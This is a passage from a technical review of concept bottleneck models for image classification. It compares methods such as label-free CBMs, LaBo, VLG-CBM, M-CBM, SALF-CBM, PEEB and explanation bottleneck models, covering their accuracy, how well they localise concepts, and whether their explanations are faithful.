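On CIFAR-100, the original model was right 70.1 percent of the time, the version with CLIP concepts 60.0 percent and the hybrid 69.1 percent. The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy through r, a direct path around the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that r mostly corrects wrong predictions.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined two advantages that the post-hoc method offered only separately. Their method needs no concept labels, and it works with any backbone. It builds the layer in five steps:

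1. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, lists the most important features of each class, the things people often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to each other, and phrases that no training images match well.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase.
4. A matrix of weights learns to turn the backbone's features into scores that rise and fall with CLIP's scores. The team drops any concept for which this works poorly.
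5. A final classifier learns to predict the class from the new scores, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The fourth step trains the layer to produce concept scores similar to CLIP's, though they don't have to match exactly. For each concept, the method rescales the layer's scores and CLIP's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every value, and maximises the cosine similarity between the two sets. Cubing gives an image three standard deviations above the mean a value of 27, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above. The layer therefore learns mainly to match CLIP's scores on the clearest examples of each concept. After training, it computes the scores from the backbone's features without CLIP.

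GPT-3 chose the concepts without seeing the images, and some of its choices are poor. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows a label-free model's explanation for a photograph of a bridegroom. The concepts that contribute most are "a wedding" (4.34), "waiting at the altar" (0.55) and "groom" (0.35). "Groom" practically repeats the answer, so the filter for class names should have removed it.

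### Selecting from hundreds of phrases

A language model can produce far more phrases than anyone would want in a bottleneck layer. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, presented a system called LaBo that turns the choice into an optimisation problem. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. After removing class names from these phrases, LaBo selects a fixed number per class so as to maximise

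F = α × discriminability + β × coverage,

where α and β set how much each part counts.

Discriminability is high for phrases that CLIP associates with only a few classes. LaBo averages a phrase's CLIP score over each class's training images, then divides each average by their total to get shares p that add up to 1. Discriminability is the sum of p × log p over the classes. If "striped chest" has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three species, the result is −0.64. "Has feathers", with a third for each species, gets −1.10, so "striped chest" is more discriminative. Because this calculation relies on CLIP's scores, a phrase can also score high by separating the classes for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

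Coverage prevents the selected phrases from all describing the same thing. LaBo measures each candidate phrase's similarity to the closest selected phrase and adds up these similarities. If the selection consisted of "striped chest", "streaked breast" and "lines on the breast", candidates about the beak and wings would have no close match, and coverage would be low. At each step, LaBo adds the phrase that increases F most. Each addition helps less as the selection grows, and for functions with this property, this method provably reaches a value within a constant factor of the best possible.

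LaBo uses CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores, so CLIP must process every new image. Debole and colleagues consider the running time a drawback. The final classifier passes its weights for each class through a softmax, which makes them all positive. A user can see which phrases have the most weight, but no phrase can count against a class or have zero weight.

The phrases helped most when training images were scarce. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35 percent accuracy across 11 datasets, against 51.69 percent for a linear probe (a weighted sum of CLIP's raw features). With four images per class, the two were almost equal. With all the training images, LaBo scored lower than the probe, at 85.72 percent against 87.38 percent.

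### Checking that a concept is visible

CLIP gives every phrase a score for every image, even if the phrase describes something invisible. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) criticises label-free models for including concepts such as "loud music", and replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector. Grounding DINO takes an image and a phrase, draws a box around each match, and gives each box a confidence value.

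GPT-3 again proposes concepts for each class, and the detector looks for them in the training images. VLG-CBM keeps boxes above a confidence threshold and drops any concept left without a box. The concept layer then trains on yes-or-no labels made from the remaining boxes. The method also crops some images to a single box and labels them with that box's concept alone, so the layer can learn from closer views.

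Srivastava and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of random scores can reproduce any linear classifier on the backbone's features, provided there are at least as many scores as features. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned its concepts. To compare models, they propose reporting accuracy together with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, where a user reads about five concepts for each class, VLG-CBM was between 4.27 and 51.09 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods.

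These gains depend on a shortcut in the labelling. The detector searches each training image only for the concepts GPT-3 listed for that image's class. If "red shoulders" is listed for just one species, only photographs of that species can have the label, and a layer that learns to predict "red shoulders" has practically learned to predict the species. De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB and found that VLG-CBM nearly matched its backbone with only one or two concepts per prediction, even after they replaced the concepts with random words.

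A later, fairer version looks for every concept in every image. With about five concepts per prediction, it named 69.12 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 76.67 percent for the backbone with its ordinary classifier. Labelling ImageNet this way is estimated to take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

### Naming features the backbone already has

GPT-3 may list concepts that the backbone can't detect and leave out others that it relies on. The reverse route avoids this by finding features in the backbone first and naming them afterwards. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the backbone's features a as a longer or shorter list h and then reconstructs them:

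h = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + b₁), â = W₂h + b.

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b and b₁ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h).

The first term keeps the reconstruction â close to the original, and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. A single number in the backbone's features often responds to several unrelated things. But with only a few entries of h active at a time, each entry tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a dark stripe across a bird's eyes.

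*Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses an autoencoder to find concepts in CLIP. Its method, DN-CBM, names each concept after the word in a large vocabulary whose text vector is closest to it, so the method works only with a CLIP backbone. Users can't specify the concepts in advance because the autoencoder determines them.

De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, extended the route to other backbones in 2026. They call their method M-CBM, for mechanistic concept bottleneck model. It has four steps:

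1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the features of a finished image classifier, and remove entries that are rarely or never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI that accepts images, ten photographs that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't. The activating photographs have the responsible region highlighted, and half of the others look similar to them. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name, which may not be a class name.
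3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, shown in grids of 25.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, followed by a sparse final classifier.

The autoencoder already gives a number for each concept, but the concept's name is only a hypothesis about what activates that entry. The team therefore adds the third step, training on GPT-4.1's labels, to tie each score more closely to its name. The finished layer no longer contains the backbone's original features, so its explanations apply to the new model and are at most an approximate guide to how the original classifier worked.

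Naming and labelling a concept cost about 16 US cents, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time would give better labels but raise the labelling cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

The team also aimed for short explanations, with about five concepts per prediction. This is an average and not a strict limit. Their measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), multiplies each score by its weight, ignores the sign, and counts how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95 percent of the total. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the M-CBM gives these contributions:

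| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Black mask across eyes | 4.64 |
| Gray body with white underparts | 1.75 |
| White wingbars on gray wings | 1.60 |
| Dark cap with pale cheek | 0.30 |
| Light gray body, black wings | 0.23 |
| All 273 others together | 0.00 |

The total is 8.52, and 95 percent of that is 8.09. The three largest contributions add up to 7.99 and the four largest to 8.29, so it takes four concepts to reach 95 percent. Averaging such counts over all images and classes gives the NCC. The bird model with an NCC of 5 still uses 271 of its 278 concepts overall, so a user can quickly understand one decision but not the whole model.

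De Santis and colleagues ran other models on the same photograph. The fairer version of VLG-CBM identified the bird correctly, based mainly on the concepts "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body" and "NOT large black spider". DN-CBM wrongly predicted a scissor-tailed flycatcher, based on "colors", "kramer" and "field". The team chose the photograph, so this comparison only illustrates how the models differ.

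*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar method with CLIP and adds a quality check. A language model rates the named concepts, and the method removes those that are hard to see, don't help separate the classes, or describe shortcuts such as the background. The resulting list is more sensible but describes less of what the backbone has learned. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a team at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics has since named features in individual patches, so users can see which regions of the image a concept comes from.

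### Newer layers built on similarity scores

Some recent designs still use similarity scores but do not rely on a language model's descriptions. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) starts from common English words. It combines adjectives and nouns into phrases such as "red apple", adds longer ones such as "made of white fur", and removes any that contain a class name.

The method then uses images to choose which phrases to keep. It takes 200,000 ImageNet photographs, without their labels, and selects the ones closest to each class by CLIP similarity. It finds the five best-matching phrases for each selected photograph and keeps the phrases that come up most often. For the passionflower, these include "purple center", whereas GPT-3 had generated a phrase about the flower's fragrance. The scores are CLIP similarities, and the final classifier uses softmax weights, as in LaBo.

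V2C-CBM and M-CBM both use images to determine the concepts, but they draw the candidates from different sources. V2C-CBM can only select from phrases built out of common words, which keeps the names short and avoids the need for a sparse autoencoder. M-CBM takes its candidates from the classifier's own features, which GPT-4.1 can describe in specialist terms such as "blue-white veil".

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the score itself. Cosine similarity treats "dog" and "animal" as two separate directions, so a model can report a dog and no animal. Their method places concepts in a curved space where each one has a cone, with a wide cone for "animal" and a narrower one inside it for "dog". The score is

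max(0, η − φ/ω),

where φ is the angle between the image and the centre of the cone, ω is the angle from the centre to the edge, and η sets how strict the test is. If η is 1, an image 20 degrees from the centre of a cone with ω = 40 degrees scores 0.5, and an image outside the cone scores 0. Most concepts therefore score exactly zero for any given image. On CIFAR-100, with no limit on the number of concepts, this method reached 72.2 percent, compared with 69.5 percent for cosine scores from the same backbone.

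### What a concept layer costs in accuracy

A concept layer nearly always makes a model somewhat less accurate than the same backbone with an ordinary classifier, according to results that Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues reported in 2022 and 2023. These results don't include hybrid versions.

| Dataset | Method | Concepts | Backbone alone | With concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
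| CIFAR-10 | Post-hoc, CLIP phrases | 206 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-free | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Post-hoc, example images | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Post-hoc, CLIP phrases | 527 | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label-free | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| CUB | Post-hoc, example images | 112 | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| CUB | Label-free | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | Label-free | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

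On CUB, the concept layer built by Oikarinen and colleagues and the post-hoc one each lost 2.4 percentage points relative to the backbone accuracy reported in the same paper. Oikarinen and colleagues write that their model outperforms the post-hoc one, but the two papers report very different accuracies for the backbone alone, although both describe it as the same network.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from using few weights. When Oikarinen and colleagues put an equally sparse classifier directly on the backbone's features, without any concepts, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1 to 74.4 percent. On CIFAR-100 it fell to 58.3 percent, below the concept layer's 65.1 percent.

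These older figures are no longer the best guide, because they were measured with dozens of concepts allowed per class. De Santis and colleagues compared several methods at an NCC of 5 on CUB, ImageNet and a seven-class skin lesion dataset. The number of concepts in each layer is in brackets.

| Method | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
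| Label-free | 58.08% (208) | 61.44% (35) | 62.20% (4,523) |
| DN-CBM | 48.12% (4,096) | 43.92% (4,096) | 60.23% (4,096) |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | 69.12% (535) | 64.55% (80) | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70% (278) | 72.75% (73) | 72.18% (2,648) |

The label-free method lost only 2.4 points on CUB with 25 to 35 weights per class, but more than 18 points when each decision was limited to about five concepts. M-CBM lost 3.0 points on CUB, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on the skin lesions. DN-CBM's results are harder to interpret because it used a CLIP backbone, and the first row gives the accuracy of other networks.

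M-CBM's lead may come as much from GPT-4.1 as from the reverse route. The older methods got their labels from CLIP or Grounding DINO, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that a better labelling model could explain some of the difference in how well the layers learn their concepts. They repeated the work with InternVL3.5, an open model, in place of GPT-4.1. Accuracy on CUB fell only to 71.40 percent, still higher than every other method in the table. On ImageNet it fell to 56.76 percent, below both the label-free model and DN-CBM. InternVL3.5 gave many features similar, generic names, and merging those features left 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648.

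With a stronger backbone and no limit on the number of concepts, the loss in accuracy nearly disappears. He and colleagues used a large version of CLIP for all three columns here.

| Dataset | Linear probe | LaBo | V2C-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 84.5% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 81.5% | 76.9% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Mean of ten datasets | 86.9% | 85.2% | 85.6% |

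The concept layers are very wide, which may explain why they seem to lose no accuracy on ImageNet. He and colleagues give a size of 50 concepts for every dataset, but by their formula the total grows with the number of classes, so this is probably 50 per class, or up to 50,000 for ImageNet. That is far more than the few hundred numbers in CLIP's image vector, so the layer hardly narrows what reaches the classifier. The softmax also gives every concept some weight in every decision. The losses of 3 to 7 points at an NCC of 5 are a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost when explanations are short enough to read.

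## Can concepts be tied to image regions and object parts?

A concept layer may give a photograph a score of 0.9 for "red beak" without using the beak. If most red-beaked birds in the training photographs also have black wings, a network can identify most of them correctly by responding to the wings. It will then give a high "red beak" score to a bird with black wings and a yellow beak, and the user cannot detect the error from the scores alone.

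In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues (2025) changed features that should be irrelevant to a concept and checked whether the concept's score changed. It did in many models used in practice, including some trained on datasets with no shortcuts to learn. Context can be useful evidence, since black wings do make a red beak more likely, but Raman and colleagues argue that relying on it endangers the separation between concepts and classes. A "red beak" score computed from the whole bird is close to a guess at the species, so it is a poor explanation of why the model chose that species.

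Two designs try to tie each concept to an image region or object part. SALF-CBM produces a map for every concept, and PEEB compares written descriptions with object parts.

### A map for every concept

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, extended the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues from one score per concept to a grid of 49. They build their spatially-aware and label-free concept bottleneck model (SALF-CBM) in four steps:

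1. GPT and a set of filters produce the list of concepts, as in the label-free method.
2. A program draws a red circle on a training image at one of 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid, and CLIP scores the marked image against every concept. The program repeats this for all positions. The circle works because CLIP tends to focus on whatever is inside it.
3. The concept layer learns to turn the backbone's features at each position into scores that rise and fall with CLIP's. It uses the same weights at every position, so it has no more parameters than an ordinary concept layer.
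4. Pooling reduces each map to a single number, and a sparse final classifier predicts the class from these numbers.

For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the second step requires scoring about 63 million marked images. This happens only once, and the finished model doesn't use the circles or CLIP.

The maps are trained on CLIP's scores for circled regions, so they share a weakness of those scores. CLIP still processes the whole photograph, so its "red beak" score for a circled patch of sky may depend partly on the bird elsewhere in the picture. Benou and Riklin Raviv want CLIP to keep this context, but it makes the training scores only partly local.

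They compared classifiers with few non-zero weights (sparse) and with no such limit (full).

| Final classifier | Model | CUB | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Backbone without concepts | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Sparse | Label-free | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| Sparse | SALF-CBM | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Full | Backbone without concepts | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
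| Full | SALF-CBM | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

SALF-CBM beat the label-free model by about three points on Places365 (scenes) and ImageNet, but by only 0.04 points on CUB (birds). With a full classifier, it also slightly outperformed the ResNet-50 backbone on Places365 and ImageNet. SALF-CBM has 2,544 concepts for Places365 and 4,741 for ImageNet, while the backbone has 2,048 features. The result is less surprising given these counts, because Srivastava and colleagues proved that this many concept scores can match the backbone whatever the scores mean. On CUB, where 370 concepts replace 512 features, SALF-CBM scored half a point below the backbone.

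To test the maps, Benou and Riklin Raviv used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the main object. They divided each map into foreground and background and compared the result with the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. Two equal areas that overlap by half have an IoU of 33 percent. SALF-CBM reached a mean IoU of 58.3 percent and labelled 76.9 percent of pixels correctly. FullGrad, the best of six heatmap methods on both measures, reached 55.8 and 73.0 percent. FullGrad had a higher mean average precision, at 88.4 percent against 85.3 percent for SALF-CBM.

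However, the segmentation test provides little evidence that the model can locate a concept like "red beak". For this experiment, the team trained a special version whose concepts were the class names, in the form "An image of a {class}". Finding a whole goose is easier than finding its beak, and the test contained no attributes or parts.

### Querying and changing a region

A user can mark any region of an image with a point, a box or a free-form mask. SALF-CBM adds up each concept's map inside the region and lists the concepts with the highest totals. In a child's drawing, the list for a dress included a fabric-like material, and the list for the ground included a field or lawn.

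The user can also change a concept in the marked region:

new map = old map + β × mask.

The mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and β is positive to strengthen the concept or negative to weaken it. The model then pools the new map and runs the final classifier again.

Benou and Riklin Raviv demonstrate both tools on an ImageNet photograph of traffic lights that SALF-CBM classified as a parking meter. A query on the lights returned mainly concepts related to signs. The team raised "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" there, with β = 1, and the prediction changed to "traffic light". This shows that the edit can work, but it is one chosen case. The team already knew the right class and picked concepts that count towards it. A still photograph also cannot show "the ability to change color", so the edit hardly corrected something the model had failed to detect.

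The location of the edit may not affect the prediction. If the pooling is an average, as is usual, adding 1 across a tenth of the image raises the pooled score by 0.1 wherever that tenth is. Strengthening "a flashing light" in the sky would then change the prediction just as much as strengthening it on the traffic lights. The map helps the user decide what to change, but the final classifier receives no information about location.

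Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, also object that SALF-CBM cannot determine which concept is most likely to be present in a region. This is probably because its training compares a concept's scores only with the same concept's scores on other images, which doesn't put different concepts on a common scale. When a query ranks "fabric" above "grass", the ranking may partly reflect a difference in scale.

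### Matching parts with descriptions

*PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses written descriptions instead of a fixed list of concepts. Its bottleneck is a table of text with one row per class and one column per body part. For birds, the 12 parts are the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eyes, legs, wings, nape, tail and throat. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, such as "stout, conical, and orange" for a cardinal's beak.

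PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a network that finds objects and parts from their names. For each part, it selects the patch vector that best matches the part's name. A small network then converts this vector so that it can be compared with the descriptions, while another draws a box around the part. The score for a class is

score(class) = s₁ · t₁ + s₂ · t₂ + … + s₁₂ · t₁₂,

where s₁ is the converted vector for the first part in the photograph and t₁ is the vector of that class's description of the part. The class with the highest total wins. A user can read the 12 matches and see which parts counted for or against a species. Since the image is compared only with text, adding a species means writing 12 short phrases.

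Pham and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a species not among the 200 in CUB. PEEB first classified it as an Indigo Bunting, another blue bird. They copied the bunting's 12 descriptions into a new row, named it Eastern Bluebird, and rewrote the throat and wings using a bird guide's description of a rusty or brick-red throat and breast. The match for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and PEEB classified the photograph as an Eastern Bluebird out of 201 classes without further training.

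This edits the model itself, unlike a change to one of SALF-CBM's maps. The new class won only narrowly, though, with a softmax probability of 4.45 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if all 201 classes had been equal. A single photograph also can't show whether the model would assign real Indigo Buntings to the new class.

### Accuracy without class names

Some CLIP classifiers, such as Menon and Vondrick's (2023), add descriptions to the class names, and users might assume the descriptions explain the prediction. Pham and colleagues tested whether they do by replacing common names with scientific ones ("Painted Bunting" with "Passerina ciris"), removing names, and giving each class descriptions from other classes. PEEB uses no class names, so the first two changes don't affect it.

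| Test | CLIP | CLIP with descriptions | PEEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, common names | 52.02% | 53.78% | 64.33% |
| CUB, scientific names | 5.95% | 7.66% | 64.33% |
| CUB, no names | – | 5.89% | 64.33% |
| CUB, wrong descriptions | – | 52.88% | 0.88% |
| NABirds (555 classes), common names | 39.35% | 41.01% | 69.03% |
| NABirds, scientific names | 4.73% | 6.27% | 69.03% |

The wrong descriptions lowered the accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's method by less than one point, so its descriptions had almost no influence on the result. PEEB's accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 0.5 percent for 200 species, because its text determines the prediction.

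PEEB's lead over CLIP is harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues trained it on about 290,000 bird photographs from almost 11,000 species, paired with GPT-4's descriptions. They removed the test photographs but kept others of the same species, so PEEB had already learned to match those birds with the same descriptions. When they removed all CUB species from the training data, accuracy on CUB fell from 64.33 to 17.90 percent. The lower figure is still more than twice the accuracy of the CLIP-based methods with scientific names, but it is a more realistic estimate of how well PEEB recognises a bird from a description alone. With further training on labelled CUB photographs, its best version reached 88.80 percent.

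The descriptions are often wrong. Pham and colleagues checked those of 20 species and found that 45 percent needed correction. Replacing them with corrected versions didn't improve accuracy, because PEEB had learned its vocabulary from the errors. GPT-4 had used the phrase "soft, creamy white" for the Blue Bunting's blue belly, the cinnamon belly of another species and the yellow belly of a third, so PEEB didn't associate "creamy white" with the color a reader would expect. A user therefore can't rely on PEEB to interpret an accurate description correctly. The team then corrected only 17 species, choosing descriptions that PEEB already responded to properly. Accuracy on those species rose by 10.8 points on average, and overall accuracy rose to 65.14 percent.

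### Tests of concept localisation

Most concept layers that use CLIP don't detect parts. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. It compared three groups of images: one class with the concept visible, the same class with it not visible, and another class that never has it. For "long tail", these were Orchard Orioles with and without a visible long tail, and Least Auklets. The table gives average CLIP scores and the share of cases in which the second group scored higher than the first.

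| Dataset | Same class, visible | Same class, not visible | Other class | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

CLIP's scores separated the classes clearly but barely depended on whether the concept was visible. The test is imperfect because images without the concept were more often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores, and because the CUB labels came from the detector Grounding DINO, which can miss a visible tail. Still, a user who takes "long tail" to mean that the photograph shows a long tail would often be misled.

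Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to repair this with a method called CHILI. CLIP's score is approximately a sum of contributions from every patch and attention head. CHILI measures how well each head's map overlaps with outlines of the concepts and gives the head a weight between 0 and 1. If a head with a weight of 0.7 contributes 2.0 to the score, CHILI counts 1.4 as coming from the object and 0.6 as context. The concept layer then uses only the contributions from the object.

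This lowered accuracy by less than one point on all three datasets, but it solved little of the problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how often an image with the concept scores higher than one of the same class without it, where guessing gives 0.5. CHILI raised this rate from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. The team acknowledges that CHILI did not fully separate object from context.

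Other tests compare heatmaps with human outlines. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images with 18 outlined attributes. Maps from post-hoc concept models had an intersection over union (IoU) of about 5 to 6 percent. Its own model, which produces concept maps as part of its calculation, got 90 percent of the concepts right but located them poorly, with an IoU of only 16 percent and less than half of the highlighted area inside the outlines.

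Results look better on smaller or more subjective checks. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports that "a blue-gray body" consistently activates on Indigo Buntings while "a red face" does not. This covers only one species, and the body takes up so much of the bird that a heatmap of the whole bird would also pass. In *Cross-Modality Image Interpretation via Concept Decomposition Vector of Visual-Language Models*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) learned concepts from images and asked people to rank how well the accompanying text matched the picture. Their model scored 66 percent better than other CLIP-based ones, but such rankings measure only whether an explanation is plausible. The team also passes its heatmaps to Segment Anything, a separate network that outlines objects, so a neat outline may come more from that network than from the concept.

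Jeon and colleagues also ran a covering test, in which they blacked out the region showing a concept and measured how far the concept's score fell. They found that VLG-CBM, which learns from detected boxes, mostly based its decisions on concepts that were in the image but localised them relatively poorly. The label-free model localised concepts better but relied more on ones that weren't there.

### Right place, wrong reading

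When SALF-CBM misclassified traffic lights as a parking meter, its map covered the traffic lights, but the concepts it found there were wrong. A correct location makes it less likely that a score comes from the background, but the model can still misidentify what is at that location.

Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens in PEEB. They counted a part's box as correct if it contained the point people had marked for that part. The boxes were wrong 16.5 percent of the time when PEEB misnamed the bird and 16.1 percent when it named the bird correctly. Most of PEEB's naming mistakes must therefore arise when it compares the parts with the descriptions. Poor boxes may still lower accuracy overall, since the nape's box was wrong in about two thirds of photographs in both groups.

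Even a correct box doesn't prove that PEEB used only the part inside it. When given just one description per species, of the body part least often visible, PEEB still identified 37 percent of birds correctly among 200 species, though a single part is rarely that distinctive. As in TAB, patch vectors mix information from different parts of the image, so the vector for a throat may also contain the colour of the wings.

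## Can written text serve as the bottleneck?

PEEB compares a photograph with descriptions that exist before the model sees it. In a language bottleneck, one model writes a new description of each image, and a second model decides from that description alone:

e = g(x), y = f(e).

Here the captioner g turns the image x into a text e, and the text classifier f turns e into a class y. A user can read e to see the classifier's input, and can correct it by typing.

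### Trained words and plain captions

In *Seeing in Words*, Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to label ImageNet photographs from the text produced by BLIP, a captioning model. With BLIP's ordinary captions, the classifier got 42.8 percent right. The team then trained a prompt for BLIP's text decoder together with the classifier, so that the words would help to predict the class. Accuracy rose to 67.1 percent, but the text became incoherent. For a photograph of an English springer, a breed of spaniel, BLIP's ordinary caption described a dog sitting in the grass with a frisbee. The trained version produced "there dog span span", followed by "bern" five times. "Span" is probably the start of "spaniel", but a reader can't tell why "bern" should count towards a springer. When the team added a penalty for text that was improbable according to a language model, accuracy was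 64.0 percent.

In *Reading Is Believing*, Udo and Koshinaka (2024) trained a classifier to sort disaster photographs from social media into seven types, such as floods and earthquakes. They left the captioners unchanged.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions from a small, basic captioner | 42.38% |
| BLIP captions | 70.55% |
| BLIP-2 captions | 78.11% |
| CLIP Interrogator text | 85.09% |
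| The image itself (best of four networks) | 84.22% |

CLIP Interrogator, a tool that suggests prompts for image generators, got the best result of the text-based systems, but its text is the hardest to read. It appears to start with a BLIP caption and add phrases that CLIP matches to the image, from a list of about 100,000. For one photograph of a storm at sea, it produced "stormy seas, stormy sea, rough seas" and a dozen similar phrases. It also often added irrelevant phrases, such as "movie poster". Among the captioners that write for people, BLIP-2 did best, scoring six points below the image classifier.

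The same photograph shows how readable text can help. BLIP's caption mentioned an oil rig on a foggy day, and the classifier labeled the photograph "not disaster". BLIP-2's caption mentioned a large wave crashing, and the classifier labeled it "hurricane". A user who read BLIP's caption could see that it left out the waves.

### Explanation Bottleneck Models

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, trained the captioner for the task while trying to preserve its English. Their model, XBM, consists of BLIP's image encoder and text decoder, followed by a classifier. Training minimises

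task error + λ × (−log p(e₀ | x)).

Here e₀ is the caption that a frozen copy of the original decoder writes for image x, and p(e₀ | x) is the probability that the decoder being trained assigns to that caption. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0.69 if this probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and it needs no human descriptions. The team set λ to 0.1, which leaves the decoder some freedom to depart from the original caption.

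The task error alone does not train the decoder to write English. Suppose the decoder produced "2 2 2" for every flycatcher and "7 7 7" for every gull. The classifier could learn this code and bring the task error to zero. When Yamaguchi and Nishida left out the distillation, the decoder produced a long string of 2s for a Yellow-bellied Flycatcher and the word "when" over and over for a lynx.

Training is also difficult because each word is an all-or-nothing choice, so a small change in the decoder's weights usually doesn't change any words. XBM therefore passes a weighted mixture of words to the classifier during training and gradually sharpens it towards single words. The finished model writes ordinary text. With distillation, the text for the flycatcher described "a small green and yellow bird" on a wire fence, with "leaves on the side". The original BLIP caption mentioned the fence and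 the leaves but no colours.

### What the random text leaves over

Yamaguchi and Nishida tested whether the decision depends on the text by replacing every description of a bird photograph with random words. Accuracy fell from 80.99 to 44.42 percent. They conclude that the text is a reliable explanation of the prediction.

Guessing would get 0.5 percent right. Random words carry no information about the photograph, so nearly all of the remaining 44 percent must come from the image features, which XBM's classifier receives along with the text. Yamaguchi and Nishida took this idea from the hybrid post-hoc models, which also send features around the concept layer. In this form, XBM does not have a true bottleneck, and a user reading the description can't tell how much of a decision came from the features.

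The result for the model without distillation supports the same conclusion. It named 61.94 percent of the birds correctly, although its text was unreadable. Either the model relied mostly on the features, or the repeated symbols in its text encoded information about the birds.

The 37-point drop is not an exact measure of how much the classifier relies on the text either. Random words are unlike the classifier's training data, so they may disrupt it as well as deprive it of information. Replacing the text with a fluent description of a different bird would be a fairer test.

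Removing the image features is more informative. Yamaguchi and Nishida did this too, with BLIP and with versions of LLaVA, which write more detailed text. These are the results on the birds:

| Source of the text | Text only | Text and image features |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, original decoder | 5.53% | 68.03% |
| XBM with BLIP | 19.52% | 80.99% |
| LLaVA 1.5, original decoder | 75.20% | 75.67% |
| XBM with LLaVA 1.6 (Vicuna) | 82.33% | 84.93% |

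With only BLIP's text, XBM keeps less than a quarter of its accuracy. LLaVA's text is nearly sufficient on its own, and the text-only version is a genuine language bottleneck. Accuracy drops more for aircraft, where the last model in the table falls from 82.08 to 68.64 percent without the image features.

However, XBM's training has no step that removes class names. LLaVA may recognise the bird and write down its species. The decision would then come before the text, and the classifier would only copy it. The explanation would be faithful but of little use, like the label-free model's "groom" for a bridegroom.

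In the workshop paper *Toward Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida claim that human feedback can also change the explanation. In the full paper, they replaced the generated text with human-written descriptions of the bird photographs, and accuracy rose from 80.99 to 82.21 percent. The gain is small given that every description was replaced, and it comes from the version that also takes the image as input.

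*Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) describes a later design for general-purpose models that excludes the image from the final step, and uses fluent text from other examples as the control. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the control text lowered accuracy from 54.98 to 12.39 percent. A model that still received the image fell only from 51.96 to 26.10 percent. But a third model, which used a plain list of concepts and no image in the final step, still scored 24.06 percent with the control text. Some of the remaining accuracy in such tests may therefore come from guessing answers from the question.

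### Caption Bottleneck Models
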